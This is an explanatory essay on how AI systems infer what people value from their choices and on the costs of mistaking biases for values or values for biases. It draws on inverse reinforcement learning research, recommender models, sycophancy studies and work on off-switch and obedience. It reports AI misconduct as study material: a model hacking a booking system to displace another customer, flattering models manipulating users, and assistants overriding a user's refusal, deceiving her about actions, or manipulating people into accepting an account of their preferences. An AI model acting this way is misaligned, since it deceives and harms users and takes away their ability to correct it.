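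The harm from a wrong β also depends on how much data the system has. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a system with complete data on a person's behaviour can have β wrong and still rank courses of action correctly, provided she errs only at random. If she drives on 88% of trips and flies on the rest, a system that sets β at 1 infers that she values the car 2 more than the plane, and one that sets it at 0.5 infers a difference of 4, but both rank the car first.

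Ghosal and colleagues also gave the simulated person systematic biases. In one test she was short-sighted and paid too much attention to the most intense moments of a route. The system that set β at 1 had an average regret of 0.37. A system that first estimated β from tasks where it knew her rewards had 0.11, and one with an exact model of her biases had 0.05. Each average is uncertain by about 0.1. Estimating β did not help when she was too optimistic about what would happen next, so treating a bias as noise works only for some biases.

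In a follow-up with seven real people, the researchers told them what each colour was worth. Estimating β helped the system learn from routes that people steered under time pressure. It made no clear difference when the system learned from people's comparisons of two finished routes. People made almost no errors in those comparisons.

### Modelling the bias itself

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) examined what a system loses by treating a systematic bias as random error. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including over-optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion, and measured how much probability the system gave to the true reward function after watching them. With the wrong model of a person, the system could do worse than if it had ignored them and kept its initial guess.

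In one of their examples, a person can reach a small reward nearby or a larger one further away, but she looks only four steps ahead and never considers the larger one. A system that assumes she is nearly rational infers that the distant reward can't be much better. It mistakes her short-sightedness for a preference, and more evidence of the same kind will make it more confident.

More surprisingly, the system often learned more from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour, as long as it modelled the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, each driver cared about speed to one of four degrees, so a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right. When drivers planned seven steps ahead, the system typically gave the true degree a probability of 25% too, because they all merged between the same two cars however much they cared about speed. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, that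 probability reached about 50%, because those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake.

Random slips can be informative in the same way. A perfectly rational Marta would drive every time, whether she preferred the car slightly or strongly. If she erred at random with a β of 1, she would drive on 73% of trips if the car was worth 1 more to her and on 95% if it was worth 3 more.

The system did not need a perfect model of the bias. Someone had to specify the kind of bias, but that was often enough to beat the assumption of random error, even when the strength of the bias was unknown.

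The main comparison also tested only one kind of error, in which people were biased and the system did not account for it. A system that wrongly assumed a bias would make different mistakes. If a far-sighted person chose the nearby reward and the system treated her as short-sighted, it would learn nothing about which reward she preferred. It might then take her to the distant one against her wishes.

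These results suggest that a system wastes information if it only discounts choices that look biased, as Horter and colleagues' method for training language models does. But their method examines the person's answer as well as the question, so someone who avoids a common trap keeps her influence. In their main tests, three judgements in four favoured the biased answer. If the method gives sound judgements a weight of 0.95 and biased ones 0.05, the sound judgements together begin with about six times the influence of the biased ones. If the judging model mistakes each kind for the other, the biased judgements together begin with 57 times the influence of the sound ones.

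In practice, the judging model sometimes got a whole category of bias backwards. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each kind to find such cases and reverse the verdicts, so the normative assumption came from the labels.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues try to reduce the mismatch by changing people's answers instead of the model (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*). Their participants compared short drives by a simulated vehicle that earned points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. Some systems assume people compare the points earned in each drive, and others assume they compare how well the vehicle chose its moves. Training brought people's answers close to either assumption, but for one of them the effect did not carry over to a new task. Outside an experiment, where nobody has set the points, such training might also teach people to leave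 something they care about out of their answers.

### Options the person never considered

A system can also be wrong about what someone was choosing from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye and she never notices a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

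The experiments tested such mistakes by simulating people who chose routes across grids containing lava, and giving the robot a wrong list of the routes each person could have taken. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with one that had the right list, so negative regret means the wrong list happened to help.

| The robot's list of her options | Could she take the best route? | Average regret |
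|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly wrong | Yes | About 0 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Partly wrong | No | 2.06 |

Wrong lists did little harm on average when the best route was open to her. The average in the last row is high because of a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In such a case, she picks the better of two terrible routes, but the robot believes that every alternative was shorter and had less lava. It concludes that she likes long routes and lava, when she dislikes both.

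Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list, which makes these disasters rarer. But a generous list also causes the mistake about the peanuts, because it includes an option the shopper overlooked. In another of their tests, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed she had rejected a lava-free route that ended elsewhere, and its regret was 0.67. Likewise, if Marta has never heard of the sleeper train, an assistant that assumes she has will conclude that she dislikes it.

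### How fast the error grows

No model of a person will be exactly right, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that even a slightly wrong one can lead to a very wrong conclusion about what the person values. The proof covers actions on a continuous scale, such as how far someone turns a steering wheel. For any model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and whose most likely actions are the ones observed. But if a system used the model to infer that person's values, its squared error would be more than half the largest possible.

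Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing the model only at the actions that appear in the data. Those actions are a tiny part of what she might do, so the model is still almost right about her, but they are the only data the system has. The researchers think real biases are unlikely to match the actions in a data set so precisely.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which requires a condition called strong log-concavity. If you plot the logarithm of the probability of any choice against the strength of the person's values, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some constant c. For example, if a growing love of chocolate has made someone less likely to pick vanilla, a further increase can't make her more likely to pick it.

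Under this condition, the expected squared error in her inferred values is at most 2/c times the average mismatch between the model and her behaviour. If c is 0.5 and the mismatch is 0.1, the limit is 0.4, and halving the mismatch halves the limit. The guarantee is weak when c is small, and Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails. They also assume that the data identify one true reward function, so their result does not address the impossibility theorem.

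Their test with real people agreed with the hopeful result. Ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a system that assumed they were skilled pilots would infer the wrong location for the landing pad they were aiming for. This error shrank as the researchers changed the system's model of the player from a skilled pilot towards one that imitated the players, and there was no sign that a small mismatch between the model and the players caused a large mistake.

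Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the usual models before the error passes a chosen threshold. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still describes this kind of inference as potentially "highly brittle" when the model is wrong. Hong and colleagues' limit also depends on the size of the mismatch, not on whether the system missed a real bias or assumed one that wasn't there, so it can't show which error is worse.

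### Both errors in a video recommender

Gorman and Armstrong built a model of a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000. Five features of each video, such as its genre and storyline, appeal to a user's preferences. Another five, such as cliffhangers, work on her irrationalities. Each feature has a score from 0 to 1, and so does her taste for it or her susceptibility to it. Let Δ_R² be the squared distance between the video and her preferences, and Δ_p² the squared distance between the video and her irrationalities. She watches to the end with probability

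e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to her, compared with 0 for doing something else.

Suppose one video has a Δ_R² of 0.05 and a Δ_p² of 0.6. The viewer has a 52% chance of finishing it, and it is worth 5 to her. A second video has a Δ_R² of 0.15 and a Δ_p² of 0.1. She has a 78% chance of finishing it, but it is worth −5 to her. A system built to maximise completed views will recommend the second video.

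Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A system that knew everything about the users and maximised completed views got a completed view 77% of the time, but gave users an average reward of about −2.4. A system that picked the video each user would enjoy most got a completed view 46% of the time and gave an average reward of about +3.

The comparison measures the danger of a system that exploits people's known biases, not the danger of misclassifying those biases. This system does not misjudge what users value, because it isn't designed to serve their values. However, a system that was designed to serve them, but counted all five irrationalities as preferences, would choose the same videos, because it would also minimize total distance. An extreme case of mistaking biases for values would therefore also give −2.4 in this model.

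Gorman and Armstrong do not model the error of mistaking a value for a bias, but their formula gives a rough estimate of its effect if the scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1. If a system serves four of a user's five preferences and dismisses the fifth as an irrationality, leaving that feature to chance, her average reward falls from about 3 to about −2. If it instead serves all five and mistakes one irrationality for a sixth preference, her reward falls only to about 2.5.

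| What the system serves | User's average reward |
|---|---|
| All five preferences | About 3 |
| Five preferences and one irrationality | About 2.5 |
| Five preferences and five irrationalities | About −2.4 |
| Four of the five preferences | About −2 |

In this model, losing one value reduces her enjoyment nearly as much as accepting five biases. Her enjoyment falls with the square of the mismatch, so one badly served preference can spoil a video that suits her in every other way. This supports Armstrong's fear of losing values, but the model also favors his case because its irrationalities do no harm in themselves and none weighs more than a preference.

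Whether users end up below zero depends on what else they could do with their time. If a perfect video were worth 15 instead of 10, even the system that exploited them would leave them at about +1.5, though the other system would still leave them better off.

### Language models and people's choices

Language models can miss a value without classifying it as a mistake. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) showed nine models a user's past choices between AI assistants. The option she chose always paired a deeper value with a superficial feature, such as avoiding harm with formal language. The one she rejected might pair justice with informal language. The researchers then swapped the features, so a model had to predict whether she would give up the value or the style.

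The models predicted that she would keep the value in only 30% of about 105,000 trials. Telling them to look for the deeper value raised the figure to 33% in a follow-up, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Showing them 40 past choices instead of five made almost no difference. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not describe the much stronger ones that have since replaced them.

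Each example fitted both explanations equally well, so a model that followed the style had not strictly made an error. The researchers describe a clearer case of the risk. A patient always picks doctors who take time to explain her options, and by coincidence they are all family doctors. An assistant that learns that she prefers family doctors will send her to another one, whether or not he explains anything. Her value then goes unserved, as it does when a value is mistaken for a bias, but a liking for family doctors or formal language would be a shallow taste, not a bias.

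People could avoid some of this by telling the assistant what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to make 13 choices between gambles and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given only a person's choices correctly predicted 74% of that person's next 13 choices. An agent given only the instructions predicted 71%, and one with no information about the person predicted 65%. An agent given two well-chosen past choices predicted as well as one given the instructions.

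The advantage arose largely because people struggled to put their preferences into words. When an AI model wrote the instructions after studying the same 13 choices, the agent that followed those instructions reached 73%. People were also poor judges of which agent suited them. Of those for whom one agent did better, only 56% picked it, which was not clearly better than chance.

Past choices helped most with people who showed conflicts like the one Savage found in his own choices between gambles. Each further conflict lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points for the agent with instructions and about 2.6 for the agent with past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may have more complicated preferences that are harder to describe.

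The experiment scored each agent against what people later chose, not what was good for them, so an agent that copied a mistake got credit for it. Suppose someone writes "always take the higher average" but keeps choosing the guaranteed sum. An agent that follows her choices scores well even if the instruction is her considered view, in which case the agent has mistaken a bias for a value. An agent that follows the instruction scores badly, and it has mistaken a value for a bias if her choices express a caution she could not put into words. The scoring penalises only the second error, which favours learning from choices.

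When a user's written instructions conflict with their choices, an agent has to decide which to trust. In such cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If Marta wrote that she wanted the fastest route but kept turning down flights, whether her assistant booked a flight could depend on which company had trained it.

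## Which error people can notice and undo

An error does less harm if someone notices it early and can stop it. Suppose again that Marta loses 2 per trip if her assistant defers to a mistaken fear and 4 if it overrides a real value. If she never discovers that she has the odds wrong, she loses 40 over twenty trips by car. If the assistant books a flight that she can't bear, she will complain after the first one, and if it then stops booking flights, she loses only 4. In that case, the error that does half as much harm per trip does ten times as much in total. But if the assistant ignores her complaints, she loses 80 over twenty flights.

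### Why satisfaction hides a mistake

When an assistant serves a bias, the person gets what she asked for, so she has no reason to complain. Her approval looks just like that of someone whose values the assistant has served. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, describes a user who asks an AI model to book a table at a full restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only that she has a table, so she gives a thumbs-up. She approves because she lacks information, but a bias can have the same effect, as with Marta, who would give a thumbs-up to every car the assistant booked.

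*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that online platforms face this problem even if they want only to make their users happy. The paper compares a platform to the host of a party where a guest has absent-mindedly eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl, thinking that the guest loves chips, when the guest hopes someone will take it away.

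In their model, a user looks at one item after another. Each item is worth v on average to her forward-looking self, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, she stays interested with probability q. But each item also has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self, in which case she goes straight on to the next one even if she has had enough. If she uses the platform at all, the averages per visit are

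benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the time when she is interested, and the second covers the time after she has had enough. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, the results are:

| Chance that an item appeals to her impulsive self | Items viewed | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
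| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 91% (10 in 11) | 20 | 0 |
| Any higher | 0 | 0 |

If a platform makes its content steadily harder to put down, a user's visits grow longer until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if nothing else about the content changes, she gets no benefit from the longest visits. She knows that she stays too long, but the platform has data only on her behaviour, and she can object only by leaving.

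Content that is harder to put down can also be better. Suppose the value of an item rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user's benefit then peaks at about 14.7, when p is 68% and she views about 12 items. Visits keep getting longer after that, up to about 30 items, by which point her benefit has fallen to zero. Time spent is therefore a good guide to her welfare only up to the peak, and the platform can't tell from the length of her visits where the peak is.

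These results depend on the assumption that only the forward-looking self's preferences count, which Bernheim rejects. If the impulsive self's enjoyment counts too, some of the extra items are worth having, and a platform that withheld them would be mistaking a value for a bias.

### What people click and what they say they want

A platform can also ask its users what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had ranked highest, mainly by predicting what the user would engage with, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

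Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, and its political tweets left readers feeling worse about the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. A company that looked only at behaviour would therefore have considered the algorithm a success, even though users said they would rather not have the political tweets it chose. The differences in ratings are small, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users in general.

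The researchers also built a timeline of the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own side may be partly a deliberate preference. Asking people what they want can therefore show that they dislike something they click on, but not whether the preferences they state are biases.

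### Flattery that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. It thinks this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

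Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' reaction. It completed the release on a Friday and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

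OpenAI missed the error because people approved of it, then caught it within days because the flattery was obvious. Milder flattery could last much longer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Afterwards, people who talked to the flattering version felt about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale than those who talked to the other version, and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. The two groups called their versions objective or fair about equally often.

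The other version had instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so these differences combine the effects of flattery and criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattery with neutral answers. In a study of 1,364 people, most had 12 conversations with an AI model over three weeks, about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Those with a flattering model felt more and more understood by it, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

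They were also less satisfied with their real social lives, which they rated 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people whose model was neutral. The difference was small, and they spent no less time with other people. But it would be hard for anyone to notice the effect and trace it to the chatbot, since people who find their friends slightly disappointing are unlikely to suspect that a chatbot is the cause.

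Enjoying flattery is not always a bias. Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The flattering model may have served something they care about if they wanted comfort, but it probably served a bias if they wanted help with a decision.

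The loss is clearer when a task has a measurable result. In an experiment for *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students each tried to fix one faulty machine-learning program with a flattering chatbot and another with an ordinary one. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the ordinary chatbot and 5% with the flattering one, and most of them did not notice the flattery.

People can recognise flattery if someone asks about it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), users rated a flattering chatbot 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than a less flattering one. People who found a chatbot fawning were somewhat less keen to use it, but finding it uncritical made almost no difference. So people may stop using a chatbot that fawns over them but keep using one that simply agrees with everything they say.

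### When an assistant corrects its users

People notice open correction more easily. Marta knows that she said no to flying, so when a plane ticket arrives in her inbox, she realizes at once that the assistant has overruled her. People also dislike being corrected. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who were told they were in the wrong trusted the model less and were less willing to use it again. A company will therefore lose customers if its assistant lectures them, and may gain some if it flatters them. This commercial pressure discourages companies from overriding people's values, but also from correcting real mistakes.

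Some forms of correction are harder to notice. Sunstein has proposed "choice engines", AI tools that would help consumers choose products that suit them when they lack information or have behavioural biases. He wants people to stay free to reject the advice. He also warns that self-interested companies could use such tools to exploit their customers, and that the AI might itself be biased.

Marta's freedom to reject advice protects her only if she knows her other options. If a choice engine treats her dread as a bias, it may rank trips by speed and safety and put the sleeper train on the third page. She might then drive or fly without learning about the option that suited her best, so she wouldn't know she had anything to complain about.

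People may welcome an assistant that replaces their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In some, Claude called people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about them without first helping users work out their own values. In others, it wrote personal messages that users sent and later regretted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Even the most common kind of severe case, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred less than once in a thousand conversations.

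In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect a genuine wish to defer to someone else. But they warn that an AI system could disempower users by substituting its own value judgements for theirs, even if its intentions are good.

None of these studies measured what happens when an assistant mistakes a user's value for a bias and acts on that mistake, so they are better evidence about flattery than about paternalism. The main reason to think a paternalistic assistant would be hard to correct is theoretical.

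### When a protest looks like another mistake

Marta's complaint can correct the assistant only if the assistant takes it as evidence of what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyses a machine built to serve a person but unsure what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let her decide whether to switch it off. If she always judges correctly, letting her decide is at least as good as the alternatives, because she will stop the machine only when it is about to make things worse for her. If she sometimes judges wrongly, a machine that is confident enough in its own judgment will expect to do better by acting without her.

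Suppose that, compared with driving, flying would leave Marta better off by 2 if her fear is a bias and worse off by 4 if it is a value. If the assistant is 70% sure that it is a bias and books the flight without asking, she gains 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.2 on average. If the assistant asks first, and she makes the right decision with probability r whether her fear is a bias or a value, she gains 1.4r − 1.2(1 − r) on average.

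| What the assistant does | Average gain if it is 70% sure of a bias | Average gain if it is 90% sure of a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, and she is always right | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Asks, and she is right 80% of the time | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| Asks, and she is right half the time | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Books the flight without asking | 0.2 | 1.4 |

An assistant that is 70% sure should ask its user when it thinks she is right more than 54% of the time. If it is 90% sure, it should ask only when it thinks she is right more than 82% of the time. So the less rational the assistant thinks she is, the less reason it has to let her decide.

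This calculation treats her errors as random, but a bias would make her refuse every time. Suppose the assistant is certain she will refuse if her fear is a value, and expects her to refuse 90% of the time if it is a bias. After she refuses, its confidence that the fear is a bias falls only from 70% to 68%, which is still above the two-thirds at which it overrides her. A louder protest won't help if the assistant expects frightened people to protest loudly. If the assistant instead expected a biased Marta to refuse only half the time, its confidence would fall to 54%, and it would book the car.

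The assistant may also have a reason to hide what it is doing. Dragan argues that a system that doesn't realise it has the wrong goal won't try to hide its actions, so people will have plenty of chances to correct it, provided it has learned to ask about important decisions. But a system that knows people would disapprove has an incentive to deceive them. An assistant that mistakes Marta's value for a bias wants to help her, yet it knows she will object. It might conclude she would be better off not learning about the flight until it is too late to cancel.

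An assistant that mistakes her bias for a value would not resist in this way. It trusts her choices, so it stops when she tells it to. But she may never want it to stop, because it keeps giving her what she asks for.

### What obedience costs

Developers could make assistants obey every refusal, even when the assistants think the person is judging badly. But Smitha Milli and three colleagues show in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers what they want from all their orders together can serve them better than one that follows each order literally.

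Suppose someone asks for the better of two options 80% of the time and otherwise asks for the worse one by random mistake. A robot that obeys her gives her the better option 80% of the time. A robot that follows the majority of three similar orders gives it to her 90% of the time, although it sometimes disobeys her. This works only because her mistakes are random, so it would not help with a false belief that makes Marta refuse every flight.

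A robot's judgement may also be worse than the person's. Milli and her co-authors found that a robot serves a person less well when its model omits something she cares about. They suggest that robots should decide intelligently when to obey, but err on the side of obedience. An assistant with no notion of dread ought to obey Marta, but it can't recognise that its model omits what matters to her.

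People may protest even when the assistant has understood them correctly. Armstrong expects that if an AI system told people what they really preferred, they would almost inevitably say no, because they object to having an account of their preferences imposed on them. Marta might reject a true claim that her fear is a mistake, so her rejection is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems.

Armstrong mentions that the system could get around this by involving people in working out the account or, if the account seemed safe enough, by subtly manipulating them into accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less and rebel more. Manipulation would also keep people from objecting when the system had got their values wrong. And many people value not being told what they want for its own sake, so imposing even an accurate account can override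 a value.

### Asking, waiting and undoing

Whether people report flattery depends on what a company asks them. They will probably say they like the flattering assistant best, but they can often tell, if asked, that it agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI promised to let users choose among several personalities. The choices people made in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that many would choose a flattering one.

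Asking questions can also help an assistant avoid mistaking a value for a bias. If Marta says she knows flying is safer and still can't stand it, the assistant could not have learned that from her bookings.

Waiting can also help people notice mistakes. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and some of the users who sent messages written by Claude regretted them only later. But a delay reveals a mistake only if its effects become visible and people can tell what caused them. After three weeks with a flattering model, people felt more understood by it than they had at the start. Waiting before a decision takes effect gives people time to reject it. For example, if the assistant proposes a flight and holds the booking for two days, Marta can still say no.

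Steps that people can undo are also safer. Driving never shows Marta what flying is like, so an assistant that always defers to her will never find out whether she is mistaken. Suppose she has ten trips ahead and agrees to try one flight, which will show her whether flying suits her. If her fear was a bias, she flies every time and gains 20. If it was a value, she loses 4 on the trial and goes back to driving. The trial is worth it on average if the chance that her fear is a bias is above 17%. Flying on all ten trips without a trial would be worth it only if that chance were above 67%.

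The lower threshold applies only if the assistant accepts her verdict. If it attributes a second refusal to the same bias, the trial is the first of ten flights, and the threshold is 67% again.

Some losses remain even when people can reverse the decision that caused them. OpenAI restored its old model in about a day, but it couldn't undo what people had already done on the new model's advice. Marta can fly next year instead of driving, but she can't get back the visits she has missed. If she flies once and hates it, she will still have spent an hour terrified.

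### Limits on steering

An assistant could also stop Marta's protests by changing what she wants. After months of carefully chosen videos, she might come to love flying, and then she would have no complaint. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast an AI system may change people's preferences. The limits apply to the gap between what a person would want under the system's influence and what they would want under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The gap may never exceed a fixed size, and its sum over time may not exceed a budget. With a budget of 10, the system could maintain a gap of 1 for ten months or 0.5 for twenty.

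Kanwal and Tran add several other rules. The system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, which would rule out exaggerated crash figures but allow true ones. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep her options open. She should also be able to look back at the end and endorse what happened. This last rule would protect her only in combination with the limit on influence, because a system could otherwise change her enough to secure her endorsement.

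That limit applies equally to good and bad changes. If the assistant helped Marta lose a fear she wanted to lose, the lasting change would use up the budget just as manipulation would. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide in cases such as addiction, where leaving people's preferences alone may do harm. They suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting. For example, developers might compare an AI tutor with a human one.

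Whoever sets the baseline and the budget is again choosing between the two errors. A tight budget protects Marta's values but also preserves her biases, and loosening it lets the assistant change more of both. Developers could exempt changes she asks for. The assistant could then help her overcome her fear if she wanted to, but it would also have a reason to influence what she asked for.
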